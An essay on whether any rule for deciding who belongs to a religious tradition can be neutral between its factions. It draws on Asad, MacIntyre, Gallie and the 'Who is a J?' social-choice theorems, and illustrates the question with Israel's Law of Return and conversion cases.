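# Whether any boundary around a tradition can be neutral between its factions

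## What a neutral boundary would have to be

A religious tradition such as Judaism, Islam or evangelical Christianity is a body of practice and argument that people carry on over generations while disputing what it requires. Its factions are groups within the tradition, or claiming to be within it, that have their own views of what it is. Many factions also disagree about who belongs. This disagreement affects outsiders who have to speak about the tradition as a whole, such as judges deciding which half of a split congregation keeps the building, census officials publishing a total, or developers whose AI system must answer questions from anyone. They all need a membership rule, meaning any test that sorts people or views into those that count as part of the tradition and those that do not, and the boundary is the result of applying that rule. Much writing in anthropology and philosophy suggests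 that no such rule can be neutral between the factions.

A user might ask a chatbot, "What does Islam say about music?" The Qur'an does not mention music directly. Some scholars read its warning against "idle talk" as covering songs, and several hadith (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did) condemn singing or instruments, though other scholars doubt that those reports are authentic. Most scholars from the Salafi and Deobandi movements, two conservative Sunni movements, conclude that Islam forbids music, though some allow a hand drum at celebrations. The Sunni jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi permitted songs unless the words, the performance or the company led people into sin. Many Sufi orders, brotherhoods devoted to mystical practice, sing and play music in worship.

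Every short answer the chatbot could give relies on a rule about who belongs to the tradition. "Islam forbids music" treats the strict scholars as speaking for all of Islam. "Most Muslims accept music within limits" depends on who counts as a Muslim, and "Scholars disagree" depends on which scholars are included. An answer that leaves out the Sufi orders agrees with critics who regard their music as foreign to Islam, while an answer that includes them contradicts those critics. A longer list has the same problem because it still has to stop somewhere, and there is usually some teacher whom a few followers call a Muslim and nobody else does.

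Islam cannot be consistently defined as whatever Muslims say it is. In *The Idea of an Anthropology of Islam*, the anthropologist Talal Asad (1986) observes that everywhere there are Muslims who say that what other people take to be Islam is not Islam at all, so a researcher who believes all of them ends up with a contradiction. The researcher could avoid this by believing each informant only about his own religion and ignoring what he says about his neighbour's. Asad rejects this approach because a Muslim's beliefs about other people's practice are among his own beliefs, and his dealings with those people sustain them. The approach is also hardly neutral, because it ignores the testimony in which strict factions explain what they think Islam is.

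### Traditions as arguments

Asad proposes that researchers treat Islam as a tradition in which people keep teaching and arguing about the correct form of a practice, with reference to its past and future. Disagreement is then a normal part of the tradition, not a sign that it is breaking down. The idea draws partly on the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whom *Innovation as a practice* quotes as calling a tradition "an argument extended through time". The argument involves external conflict with people from other traditions and internal conflict among the tradition's own adherents. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) adds that the argument is about authoritative texts and voices, which participants accept as given and use as the starting point for debate.

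On this account, factions that dispute membership disagree about whether their conflict is internal or external to the tradition. For example, one faction may call another a foreign sect, while the other replies that both are arguing within one faith. An outsider who classifies the conflict as either internal or external therefore takes a side in it. Listing the tradition's authoritative voices raises the same difficulty, because the list already determines which views belong to the tradition.

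MacIntyre's concept of a tradition is loose. *MacIntyre, Weber and institutional logics* reports Porter's complaint that he never defined "tradition", and that in his later books he moves between a wide sense (an overall social and moral orientation) and a narrow one (a focused inquiry). Only the wide sense fits Judaism or Islam, because most of their members are not conducting any inquiry.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie examines why such arguments go on without end. He imagines a championship with no points system, referee or closing date. Every team bowls at something like skittles, but each has its own style, with one relying on speed and another on direction. The champions are whoever plays the game best. Supporters of each team call their own side the champions and try to win over everybody else. At any moment the side with the largest and loudest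 following is the champion in effect, and rival supporters can admit this while denying that it plays best.

Gallie calls a concept essentially contested when using it properly inevitably involves endless dispute about its proper use. He sets seven conditions. The concept must praise some achievement, the achievement must be complex, people must be able to rank its parts in different orders, and it must be open to change that nobody can predict. Users must also know that others contest their use of the concept, and have some grasp of the others' criteria. The last two conditions distinguish a real contest from a confusion over words. All parties must acknowledge the authority of an original exemplar, and it must be plausible that their competition helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. The Christian tradition is among his examples. Adherence to a religion, as in "a Christian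 life", seems to him to fit the conditions more closely than art, democracy or social justice do, though he wonders whether Christians *must* use the phrase against one another. He leaves the example early, partly because he does not know the apologetic literature.

In Gallie's game, the teams' supporters argue over which team plays best and take for granted that all the teams are playing, whereas religious factions in a boundary dispute often deny that their rivals belong to the religion at all. Gallie considers the objection that the teams may share only a deluded belief that they are playing the same game. He answers that they are playing the same game if each team derived its style from an exemplar, a way of playing that all of them acknowledge. Applied to religion, this answer is itself a membership rule. It would admit more or less every group that traces its way of life to Jesus, or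 to Muhammad, which is close to what inclusive factions want but far too broad for strict ones.

The condition about praise suggests that a boundary might be neutral if its label carried no praise. Gallie remarks that when people are merely classifying facts, it would be absurd, without special reasons, to insist on one scheme over another that is logically just as good. Census officials can probably use "Christian" as a purely descriptive label in their own tables. But the total also reaches readers for whom belonging brings honour, and sometimes money or votes, and the factions will read it with those stakes in mind.

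These disputes can still be rational. Gallie argues that one side's evidence can give a waverer on the other side good reason to switch, and that even opponents it doesn't convert can recognise its force. So an outsider can describe a tradition badly even if no description of it is neutral.

### Senses of "neutral"

Suppose a city offers its Muslims one seat on an advisory council. The larger of its two congregations holds that the smaller left Islam long ago, while the smaller regards both as Muslim. A city clerk has to decide whether members of the smaller congregation may run for the seat and vote.

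A rule has neutrality of effect if it leaves no faction better or worse off than another. The clerk is unlikely to find one. If she lets the smaller congregation in, it gets the recognition it claims, and the larger one has to share its seat with people it regards as impostors. If she keeps the smaller congregation out, it goes unrecognized and the larger one keeps the seat to itself. She could abolish the seat and leave both with nothing, but then she would have no membership rule.

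A rule has a neutral justification when the reasons for it do not assume that any faction's view of the tradition is correct. The clerk might admit everyone who signs a register, on the ground that city staff are not competent to examine anyone's faith. That reason does not depend on whether the smaller congregation is Muslim, but the larger one still loses. Political philosophers regularly distinguish these two senses of neutrality, according to *Liberal Neutrality: A Compelling and Radical Principle*, which adds that the word has many more senses than most discussions allow for. One is Patten's neutrality of treatment, under which institutions accommodate rival views equally. A rule can also be neutral in content without having a neutral justification. According to *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, Larmore thinks that John Stuart Mill's principles are neutral between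 ways of life but rest on the disputed value of individuality.

Procedural neutrality requires choosing the rule by a process that gives every participant, or every view, the same standing. The clerk could let the city's Muslims vote on who is a Muslim, but she would first have to know who may vote. She could pick one of the proposed rules at random, which would treat the proposals alike, but she would still have to decide whose proposals to include. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, applies Gallie's idea to medical education and advises the profession to involve patients, trainees and dissenting clinicians in defining its concepts, so that debate does not become fixed on one faction's exemplar. The advice is sensible, but someone still has to choose which patients, trainees and clinicians take part.

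It also matters whether a rule favours a faction by design or only in outcome. Suppose the clerk excludes anyone whom the council of the larger congregation disowns. This rule favours that congregation by design, because its council would keep the veto even if the two congregations swapped sizes. A plain vote among registered residents favours the larger congregation only in outcome, because after a swap the seat would go to the other. Real procedures tend to mix the two. The open register that comes before the vote favours the smaller congregation by design, because it matches that congregation's view of who is a Muslim at any size, even when its candidate loses.

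### The argument against neutral boundaries

The case against neutrality runs as follows.

1. Factions dispute who belongs to the tradition.
2. A membership rule gives a verdict on the disputed members, that is, on the people or groups whom some factions count as belonging and others do not.
3. Each verdict matches some faction's claim.
4. So no membership rule is neutral in effect.
5. The reasons for any rule also rest on a contested view of what makes someone a member.
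6. So no membership rule is neutral in justification either.

Steps 1 to 4 are comparatively easy to defend. The first is an observation, and Asad's point about Muslims who deny that other people's Islam is Islam is an example. The second describes what a membership rule is for. The third follows from the definition of a disputed member, because if some factions include the member and others exclude it, either verdict agrees with some factions and contradicts others.

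Two complications remain. First, a rule might return a third verdict, "disputed", which matches neither claim. Courts and electoral officers mostly cannot use it, since a person either votes or does not. An AI system can, but applying the label to a group that has never doubted its own membership already concedes something to the group's opponents, and if one faction's objection is enough to earn the label, it will apply to almost everyone. Second, gains and losses might cancel. If factions A and B each vouch for a disputed group that the other rejects, a rule that admits both groups gives each faction one win and one loss. So step 4 holds for each disputed member taken singly, but for a whole rule only if the wins and losses don't balance. An exact balance is logically possible but very unlikely, since factions care about different things and care unequally.

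The dispute depends on step 5, and the writers who seem to support that step support it less than one might expect. Asad concludes that there cannot be a universally acceptable account of a living tradition. He is probably right, but an account can be neutral without being acceptable to everyone, just as a losing team may reject a fair referee's decision. Gallie denies that any general principle can settle which contestant uses a concept best, but a membership rule need not settle that. MacIntyre goes furthest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* quotes him as holding that there is "no standing ground, no place for enquiry" apart from what some tradition provides, and describes his position as opposed to any neutral third-party forum for judging between moral traditions. Yet the clerk in the example could belong firmly to another tradition, such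 as Buddhism, and have no stake in a quarrel between two mosques. MacIntyre's view supports step 5 only if her tradition also gives her an idea of religion that favors one side. This does happen, since an official who regards religion as a matter of private conviction will naturally ask people what they believe, which favors factions that define membership by belief over those that define it by birth. It is much less clear that it must happen.

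An opponent of step 5 will cite reasons that involve no theory of membership, such as cost, privacy, or officials' incompetence in matters of faith. The clerk's register rested on such a reason. A defender can answer that these reasons support collecting signatures, but that treating the signatories as the city's Muslims takes a further premise about what a signature is worth. The liberal tradition from Rawls through Larmore and Kymlicka to Patten bears on whether that answer succeeds. If it does, even-handedness may still be possible. This is the weaker aim of treating factions alike where their cases are alike, without claiming to stand outside the dispute.

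The argument has no step about procedure, so a defender of neutrality could still look for it there. The argument also makes a claim about *any* rule, so it needs testing against rules of different kinds. The main candidates are below, with the point at which each seems to rely on a contested view.

| Rule | Who or what counts | Where a contested view comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Whoever claims to belong | Some factions require birth, initiation or acceptance by others |
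| Descent | Children of members | Someone must choose which parent matters, and converts need separate treatment |
| Practice | People who keep certain observances | Someone must choose the observances |
| Founding doctrine | People who affirm a creed or text | Someone must choose the text and interpret it |
| Hierarchy | Whoever the tradition's authorities accept | Breakaway groups deny that those authorities are legitimate |
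| Majority | The view or group with most members behind it | Someone must first decide who the members are |
| Head count | Everyone who fits a surveyor's working definition | Different definitions make the factions different sizes |
| Mutual recognition | Those whom other members recognise | Someone must choose the first recognisers |

Rules based on descent, majority or mutual recognition all depend on existing members to decide who belongs. A child belongs because a parent did, a majority is a majority of members, and recognition counts when it comes from someone who already belongs. These rules therefore need an initial set of members, and a faction that controls that set may be able to control the boundary without controlling anything else.

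## Letting members judge one another: the "Who is a J?" theorems

A membership rule could work without an initial set of members if everyone, including claimants, judged everyone and a formula combined the judgments into one list. In *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* (1997), the philosopher Asa Kasher and the economist Ariel Rubinstein investigated which formulas could do this. They used methods from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's opinions into one decision. J can stand for any group, but one of their motivating cases was who counts as a Jew under Israel's Law of Return.

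Their model has n people, N = {1, …, n}. Each person i hands in a list Jᵢ of the people he counts as Js, and he may leave himself off. A membership rule is a function that takes only these n lists and returns one official list J, also drawn from N. People who believe that Jewishness passes through the mother can apply that test when they fill in their lists, but Craven (2022) points out in *Self-designation and group allocation* that other people's opinions may then outweigh theirs. So a faction that regards membership as a fact of birth or divine law could object to the model itself, whatever axioms are imposed on the rule.

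The axioms are conditions that a reasonable rule might have to meet. Below, J′ is the official list that results from a second set of lists J₁′, …, Jₙ′.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Anyone on every list is a J, and anyone on no list is not | If i ∈ Jₖ for all k, then i ∈ J. If i ∉ Jₖ for all k, then i ∉ J |
| Symmetry | Two people get the same verdict if they judge everyone else alike, everyone else judges them alike, and they judge themselves and each other alike | If Jᵢ − {i, h} = Jₕ − {i, h}; i ∈ Jₖ ⇔ h ∈ Jₖ for all other k; i ∈ Jᵢ ⇔ h ∈ Jₕ; and h ∈ Jᵢ ⇔ i ∈ Jₕ; then i ∈ J ⇔ h ∈ J |
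| Monotonicity | Gaining a supporter never costs anyone a place, and losing one never wins a place | If i ∈ J and one person k adds i to Jₖ, then i ∈ J still. If i ∉ J and k removes i from Jₖ, then i ∉ J still |
| Independence | A person's status changes only if opinions about that person change or somebody else's status changes | If i ∈ Jₖ ⇔ i ∈ Jₖ′ for all k, and k ∈ J ⇔ k ∈ J′ for all k ≠ i, then i ∈ J ⇔ i ∈ J′ |
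| Liberal principle | If anyone claims to be a J, there is at least one J. If anyone denies being a J, there is at least one non-J | If i ∈ Jᵢ for some i, then J ≠ ∅. If i ∉ Jᵢ for some i, then J ≠ N |

Kasher and Rubinstein prove that self-identification, J = {i : i ∈ Jᵢ}, is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms. The result is surprising because the liberal principle looks weak. It only prevents the official list from including no one or everyone when somebody objects, and it doesn't protect any particular person's claim.

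The proof shows that the weak liberal principle, combined with the other axioms, forces a rule to admit everyone who lists themselves. Suppose a rule satisfies the axioms but leaves out Ruth, who lists herself. If everyone else removes her from their lists, she only loses support, so by monotonicity she stays out. Call the people now on the official list M. Next, suppose the lists change so that Ruth and each person in M list only themselves, and everyone else lists nobody. By consensus, anyone whom nobody lists is out. By symmetry, Ruth and the people in M are either all in or all out, and the liberal principle rules out the second case, so they are all in. But opinions about Ruth are the same as before this second change, since she still lists herself and nobody else lists her, and everyone else's official status is also the same. Only Ruth's status has changed, which violates independence.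 A mirror-image argument covers people who leave themselves off their own lists.

Kasher and Rubinstein call this a purely logical exercise and do not endorse self-identification. They compare it to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that only dictatorship satisfies a few plausible conditions on ways of combining rankings. Nobody takes Arrow's result as an argument for dictatorship. Readers who dislike self-identification in a concrete case can use Kasher and Rubinstein's theorem to find out which axiom they reject.

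An opponent of self-identification has to reject symmetry, independence or the liberal principle. Kasher and Rubinstein claimed that their result also needs consensus and monotonicity, and for each of the five axioms they offered a rule that supposedly violates only that one. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"*, found that two of these examples fail. The example for consensus uses an odd number of people. If an odd number of them list themselves, the rule admits those people, and otherwise it admits everybody else. When three people all hand in blank lists, zero people list themselves, which is an even number, so the rule admits all three. This violates the liberal principle too, because each of them denies being a J. The example for monotonicity, which admits whoever lists only himself, also violates other axioms. No other examples could work,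 because symmetry, independence and the liberal principle together imply consensus and monotonicity.

### Which axiom to reject

Craven, who extends the theorem to more than two categories, considers the liberal principle the most vulnerable of its conditions. Majority rule violates it and satisfies the rest. If nine people each list only themselves, each gets one vote out of nine, so majority rule returns an empty list. Craven thinks this is hard to defend for a census, since anyone who rejects the liberal principle has to say that a category is better left empty than filled by people who merely say they are in it. An empty list is less strange for a religion, because a faction that requires an unbroken line of initiation could hold that the line has died out and that no number of claimants can revive it. Kasher and Rubinstein think that fairness seems to require some self-determination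 for political groups but not for professional ones. A religion's factions disagree about whether it resembles a nation or a profession in this respect.

A faction with a hierarchy has reason to reject symmetry, because it believes that some people's judgments count for more than others'. Miller (2006), in *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification*, drops independence and instead requires consistency between questions. A survey to find people who are both officers and gentlemen should produce the same names whether it asks about the combination or about each part separately. Majority rule fails this test. Suppose one judge thinks a man is both, another thinks he is only an officer, and a third thinks he is only a gentleman. Two of the three call him an officer and two call him a gentleman, but only one calls him both. With a matching condition for "either/or" questions, and excluding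 rules that ignore the judges' opinions, Miller proves that a single opinion must decide each person's status. That opinion could be the person's own or a dictator's, and Miller rules out the dictator only by adding an axiom that treats people alike. Cho and Ju (2017), in *Multinary group identification*, find much the same with more than two groups. Many one-vote rules, including dictatorship, satisfy their other axioms, but adding symmetry leaves only self-identification.

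Equal treatment also removes a parent's say over a child. Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019), in *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems*, replace the liberal principle with an axiom that gives every person the final say on whether somebody, not necessarily himself, is a member. They have in mind parents who choose a child's religion. In any society of more than two people, this axiom and symmetry together again leave self-identification as the only possible rule, because symmetry compares people by what is on the lists, and the lists do not show who is whose parent.

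### When everyone agrees that some but not all are Js

A stricter form of independence allows only opinions about a person to affect that person's status: if i ∈ Jₖ ⇔ i ∈ Jₖ′ for all k, then i ∈ J ⇔ i ∈ J′. Kasher and Rubinstein combine it with consensus in a setting where everyone agrees that some people are Js and some are not, so every list, including the official one, must name at least one person and omit at least one. The only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's list is always the official list.

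Majority rule fails here because it can break the shared assumption. If three people submit the lists {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, each of them gets two votes out of three, so the official list includes everyone, even though all three agreed that someone is not a J. Admitting only the people with the most votes, and using a fixed list if everyone ties, would avoid this. But a person could then lose their place merely because someone else gained support.

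Saporiti (2011), in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*, derives the dictator for more than two people by studying powerful groups, which can impose their shared opinion about a person even when everyone else disagrees. Suppose that, among three people, person 1 alone is powerful and so are persons 2 and 3 together. Person 1 lists himself and person 3, while the other two both list 2 and 3. Person 1 gets in because he lists himself, person 2 because 2 and 3 both list him, and person 3 because everyone does. The official list then includes everyone, which the setting forbids. So any two powerful groups must overlap, and Saporiti shows that the overlap is also powerful. He also shows that, of any group and its complement, one is powerful. A powerful group can therefore be narrowed repeatedly until only one person, the dictator, remains.

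The theorem has little bearing on religious boundaries because it covers every combination of lists in which each person thinks that some but not all are Js, even if no two people agree on a single name. In most real disputes, every faction accepts at least one person as a member and rejects at least one other, such as the Buddhist clerk who handles the two mosques' quarrel. If there is always one agreed member and one agreed outsider, consensus alone ensures that the official list includes someone and leaves someone out, and majority rule satisfies both axioms without a dictator.

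### Consent rules and Kasher's procedure

Samet and Schmeidler (2003), in *Between liberalism and democracy*, describe a range of rules between self-identification and majority rule. These consent rules have two thresholds, s and t, and a person counts toward both in his own case. Someone who lists himself is a J if at least s people list him, and someone who leaves himself off is a non-J if at least t people leave him off. Self-identification is the case s = t = 1, and higher thresholds give other people more influence. At one extreme (s = n, t = 1), a person is a J only if everybody lists him, and at the other (s = 1, t = n), being listed by any one person is enough. The thresholds must satisfy s + t ≤ n + 2. Otherwise a person could be a J while denying it and stop being one by claiming it.

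Samet and Schmeidler's 1998 draft of *Between Liberalism and Democracy* uses a single threshold for both cases and compares the rules to nominations for office, where a candidate needs some supporters but not a majority. The draft derives the rules from monotonicity, the strict form of independence, symmetry and duality. Duality requires that polling people about who is a J produce the same boundary as polling them about who is not. Cho and Moreno-Ternero's *On reaching social consent* derives the two-threshold family from other axioms. So rules other than self-identification can also be derived from plausible axioms.

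The draft also examines a demand that strict factions often make, that only real members should decide who is a member. In its example, once a rule has produced a list of Hobbits, changing what non-Hobbits think about the people on the list should not alter the list. Samet and Schmeidler prove that self-identification is the only rule that meets this condition along with monotonicity, duality and strict independence. A strict faction would be unlikely to accept self-identification, because it wants the undisputed members to act as judges. Samet and Schmeidler note that a rule giving them that role violates independence, since a person's status then depends on opinions about who the judges are.

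Kasher had already proposed a procedure of roughly this kind. He wanted to derive it from fairness alone, meaning that no view of who is a J starts with any privilege over another. The procedure begins with J(0), the people on everyone's list. It adds everyone whom at least one member of J(0) lists, then everyone whom the new members list, and so on until nobody is left to add. Kasher and Rubinstein report that it satisfies all their axioms except the liberal principle. They acknowledge that nobody has explained why the process should begin with the people on everyone's list instead of, say, the people who list themselves. Later writers study both options, which Erdélyi, Reger and Yang call the consensus-start-respecting and liberal-start-respecting rules in *The Complexity of Bribery and Control in Group Identification*.

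Choosing a starting point is the initial-set problem again, and starting with the people on everyone's list is fragile. If one person lists only himself and at least one other person leaves him off, nobody is on everyone's list, so the procedure has no one to start with and never admits anyone.

### Nine people and two factions

Suppose there are nine people. Five strict members list only themselves and each other, and four broad members list all nine. Self-identification admits all nine. Majority rule admits the five strict members, who have nine votes each, and excludes the broad members, who have four each. Kasher's procedure starts and ends with the five strict members, because none of them lists anyone else. A consent rule admits all nine if s is at most 4 and only the five strict members otherwise. The threshold t has no effect because all nine list themselves.

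In this example, any rule that satisfies consensus and symmetry must return either five names or nine. Consensus requires the rule to include the five strict members, and symmetry requires it to include all four broad members or none of them. So the official list always matches one faction's list exactly.

If one strict member recognises the broad group, Kasher's procedure admits all nine, because one insider's recognition is enough. Majority rule also admits all nine, since the broad members now have five votes. Under Kasher's procedure, however, the other strict members can all strike the dissenter from their lists. He is then no longer on everyone's list, none of the four remaining judges vouches for him, and the official list shrinks to four. Under majority rule he keeps his vote whatever they think of him, and all nine stay in. This fits a general result in Samet and Schmeidler's draft.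 Under any rule that satisfies monotonicity and strict independence, nobody gains by handing in a false list, provided that each person's wish to see someone in or out does not depend on who else gets in. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (2026) describes the motive behind such purges, which is that members who care about a group's decisions come to care about who makes them. It argues that for some populations no reasonable voting rule makes membership stable.

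Next, change the sizes to four strict members and five broad ones, with the same opinions as before. The table compares the results.

| Rule | Five strict, four broad | Four strict, five broad |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | All nine | All nine |
| Consent rule with s at most 4 | All nine | All nine |
| Majority vote of all nine | The five strict | All nine |
| Majority vote of undisputed members | The five strict | The four strict |
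| Kasher's procedure | The five strict | The four strict |

In the second column, a vote of all nine admits everyone by five votes to four, while a vote of the undisputed members excludes the broad group by four to nil. Broad members recognise strict ones but are not recognised in return, so the undisputed members are always the strict faction. If there were one strict member and eight broad ones, the strict member would be the only voter under the second rule.

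All the rules in the table satisfy symmetry, meaning that they treat any two people in matching positions alike, whatever their names. Symmetry does not limit how differently a rule treats a strict and a broad member, because their positions do not match. Everybody lists the strict member, but only the broad faction lists the broad member. A rule can therefore treat individuals as equals and still favour a faction by design. Self-identification always produces the broad faction's list, and a vote of the undisputed always produces the strict faction's list.

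Majority rule is the only entry where the larger faction wins in both columns. It also has the strongest formal claim to equal treatment. Samet and Schmeidler consider two further axioms, one requiring that it not matter who casts which vote and the other that every candidate face the same test. When n is odd, simple majority is the only one of their rules that satisfies either axiom. But the nine people must be in N before they can vote. If the five broad voters are impostors, as the strict faction believes, the result in the second column is what we would expect when impostors vote on themselves, but if they are members, a vote without them is rigged. The model takes N as given, so it cannot settle whether the five are members.

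An outsider might instead ask only whether the two groups belong to the same religion, whatever it is called. Kasher and Rubinstein also have a theorem for this version, in which each person divides the society into unlabelled classes. The only rules that satisfy suitably adapted versions of consensus and independence are oligarchies, in which two people belong together if and only if every member of some fixed group puts them in the same class. Only the oligarchy that includes everybody treats all persons alike. It gives each person a veto over unity, so a faction that wants a separation gets it, however small it is.

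### A lottery or a graded list

Since every rule so far returns one faction's list, a coin toss between the lists might seem fairer. In the nine-person case, it would give each list an even chance. Drawing a person at random and adopting his list also avoids one objection to dictatorship, because everybody has the same chance of being the dictator. A lottery between two agreed lists is probably the best candidate for procedural neutrality in this setting.

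As with the city clerk's random pick among proposed rules, the difficulty is deciding which lists enter the draw. If every distinct list gets one ticket, the strict faction can split over a single name and hold two of the three tickets. If every person gets one ticket, splitting does not help, but the odds depend on the size of the factions (five to four for the strict list, and four to five after the change), so it matters again who is in N. If anyone at all may submit a list, the eccentric who recognises only himself has a chance of becoming the sole J. Someone therefore has to screen the entries. The obvious way is to accept lists only from members, but that requires already knowing who the members are, which the lottery was supposed to decide.

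Even if the two lists were equally likely to be adopted, the factions would have unequal stakes. The strict members are on both lists, so they risk only having to share the name with the broad members, who could themselves be excluded.

A grade can fall between the two factions' verdicts, so graded membership seems more promising. If each person gives everyone a grade from 0 to 1 and the official grade is the average, the five strict members in the original example get 1 and the four broad members get 4/9, which matches neither faction's claim. But Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019) prove in *Fuzzy Group Identification Problems* that graded versions of the axioms that single out self-identification (monotonicity, consensus, independence and the liberal principle) leave only the rule that gives each person the grade he gives himself. Under that rule, all nine would be full members.

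The dictator theorem is less robust to grading. Fioravanti and Tohmé find that the result depends on how "some but not all are Js" is translated into grades. If each person's grades must include at least one 1 and at least one 0, and so must the official grades, dictatorship is still the only possible rule. If each set of grades only has to avoid being all 1s or all 0s, other rules become possible. Under some combinations of conditions, no rule is possible.

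Neither faction has much reason to accept the averaged grades. They rank every strict member above every broad one, which the broad faction denies, and they make the broad members nearly half Js, although the strict faction thinks nobody can be partly a J. The broad members' grade also rises from 4/9 to 5/9 when the factions change sizes, even though nobody has changed his mind about what makes someone a J. And when the list is used to decide something, such as who may vote or be buried in the cemetery, someone must set a cut-off. A cut-off at one half gives the same result as majority rule, and one at 4/9 gives the same result here as a consent rule with s = 4.

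## Who is a Jew for a state and for a school

Israel's Law of Return, one of the cases behind the "Who is a J?" theorems, gives every Jew the right to immigrate and become a citizen. Israel's parliament passed it in 1950 without defining who is a Jew. In 2009, British judges had to decide whether a state-funded Jewish school could turn away a boy whom the Chief Rabbi's office did not recognise as Jewish. Between them, officials and judges in the two countries have tried to settle who is a Jew by descent, self-identification, religious practice and deference to a rabbinic authority.

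### Descent and conversion in three movements

Orthodox, Conservative and Reform Jews all accept that a person can be a Jew by birth or by conversion. Conservative Judaism is usually called Masorti in Britain and Israel. Orthodox and Conservative Jews follow halacha, Jewish religious law, under which Jewish status passes by birth only through the mother. Since 1983 the Reform movement in the United States has also accepted the child of a Jewish father and a non-Jewish mother, provided the child takes on a Jewish identity through public religious acts.

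To convert under halacha, a candidate accepts the commandments before a court of three rabbis and immerses in a ritual bath, and men also undergo circumcision. Conservative rabbis generally require all of this, while Reform practice varies. But Orthodox authorities mostly do not accept the other movements' rabbinical courts, so a woman can complete every step before Conservative rabbis and still not be a Jew by Orthodox standards. Cranmer explains in *Who is a Jew?* (2010) that Masorti Jews accept halacha as binding and believe it has developed over time. Orthodox and Masorti Jews therefore disagree less about the rule than about who may apply it.

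Under the descent rule, that quarrel extends to a convert's descendants. If Orthodox rabbis reject a woman's conversion, they also reject her children and her daughters' children as Jews, however observant the family is. Under the same rule, people in the maternal line of a family that gave up Judaism generations ago are still Jews, including some who don't know it.

### The monk, the naval officer and the 1970 amendment

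Oswald Rufeisen was a Polish Jew who rescued other Jews during the Nazi occupation. He became a Catholic while hiding in a convent and later joined the Carmelite order as Brother Daniel. He applied to settle in Israel under the Law of Return, as a Jew by nationality and a Catholic by religion. His mother was Jewish, and under halacha a Jew who converts to another religion is still a Jew.

The Supreme Court of Israel rejected Rufeisen's claim in December 1962. According to the archive description in EHRI's *Judgement* (1963), the judges unanimously treated religious law as irrelevant, and the majority relied on the popular meaning of "Jew", which they thought excluded someone who had left the faith. JTA's *Israel Supreme Court Rejects Convert's Application for Citizenship* reported the reasoning that religious, non-religious and anti-religious Jews all share the heritage of the Jewish people,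 and that a Jew cannot cut himself off from that past and remain one. Justice Haim Cohn was the only dissenter. In *Brother Daniel* (1962), he agreed that Rufeisen was still a Jew under halacha and that halacha should not govern the Law of Return, but he did not think the law allowed the state to turn Rufeisen away.

The ruling favoured people who saw the Jews as a nation with a common history, many of them secular, over anyone who thought that birth was enough. On this question the Orthodox rule was broader. The judges had to choose whose usage of "Jew" to follow, even though popular usage seems neutral because it involves no theology. Passages from the judgment that the Jewish Agency reproduces refer to the word's everyday meaning among Jews. That standard excludes Rufeisen's own usage unless he is already a Jew, and it gives no special weight to the rabbis, who would have called him one.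 According to the same passages, "Jew" keeps its religious meaning in the law on marriage and divorce, so Rufeisen was a Jew under one Israeli statute and not under another. He later became a citizen through the ordinary naturalisation procedure for non-Jews, as JTA's *Brother Daniel Given Israeli Citizenship but Not Under Law of Return* reported.

At the end of the 1960s the court reached a very different kind of decision in the case of Benjamin Shalit, a Jewish naval officer who had married a non-Jewish Scottish woman. He wanted the population registry to list their children as Jewish by nationality and leave the entry for religion blank. The Interior Ministry refused. The Media Line's *Who Decides Who Is Jewish?* describes a January 1960 document containing the ministry's definition of a Jew, which required a Jewish mother or a conversion according to halacha. Shalit won by five votes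 to four. According to Israel365 News' *Knesset Rejects "Who is a Jew" Bill Limiting Jewish Registration*, the majority reasoned that neither a clerk nor the court could determine Jewish identity.

In practice this was self-identification, with a parent making the claim. The reasoning was similar to that behind the city clerk's open register. Secular Israelis gained a way for their children to be Jews without any religion, and Orthodox Israelis saw the state registering children as Jews even though halacha did not count them as Jews.

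The Knesset responded in 1970 by writing a definition into the Law of Return. The law defines a Jew as someone who has a Jewish mother or has converted to Judaism, and who does not belong to another religion. The amendment also extended the right to immigrate to the children and grandchildren of Jews, and to spouses, even if they are not Jewish.

The amendment gave every faction part of what it wanted. Orthodox parties gained the maternal rule, which overturned the result in Shalit's case. The clause excluding members of other religions kept the result in Rufeisen's case, contrary to halacha. Reform and Conservative Jews benefited because the amendment did not specify which rabbis had to perform a conversion. People in the position of Shalit's children no longer counted as Jews under the law but could still immigrate as the children of a Jew. The gains and losses came fairly close to balancing,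 but the dispute continued because each faction still cared about what it had lost.

### Whose conversions count

Much of the later litigation concerned the word "converted". According to the abstract in Versa's *Law of Return*, the state argued in Rogachova v. Ministry of Interior (2016) that a conversion in Israel should count only if it was done through the state's conversion system. The Supreme Court disagreed and required the Interior Ministry to recognise private Orthodox rabbinical courts too, as long as reputable rabbis led them and their standards were rigorous.

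In 2021 the court held that Reform and Conservative conversions performed in Israel also count for citizenship. Israel365 News reports that the judges read the statute's words about conversion as covering them. A convert still needed a religious body to accept her and could not simply identify herself as Jewish, but the state now deferred to several religious authorities instead of one. Reform and Conservative Jews gained recognition, while the Orthodox-controlled Chief Rabbinate kept its authority over marriage and divorce, where it does not accept their conversions, as The Media Line's *Israeli Ministers To Vote on Bill Rejecting Non-Orthodox Conversions for Citizenship Eligibility* notes.

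Opponents of the broader rules have since tried to change the statutes. In July 2025 Avi Maoz, the only member of the Knesset from the religious nationalist party Noam, proposed abolishing the right of Jews' non-Jewish grandchildren to immigrate. He wrote in the bill's explanatory notes that many people who had severed all ties with the Jewish people were exploiting this right. The Knesset rejected the bill by 54 votes to 18, although both ultra-Orthodox parties supported it, according to Sokol's *Bill to limit Law of Return shot down*. An estimated 500,000 people have immigrated under the provision since 1970, according to Jewish News' *Knesset bill would narrow eligibility for Israel citizenship*.

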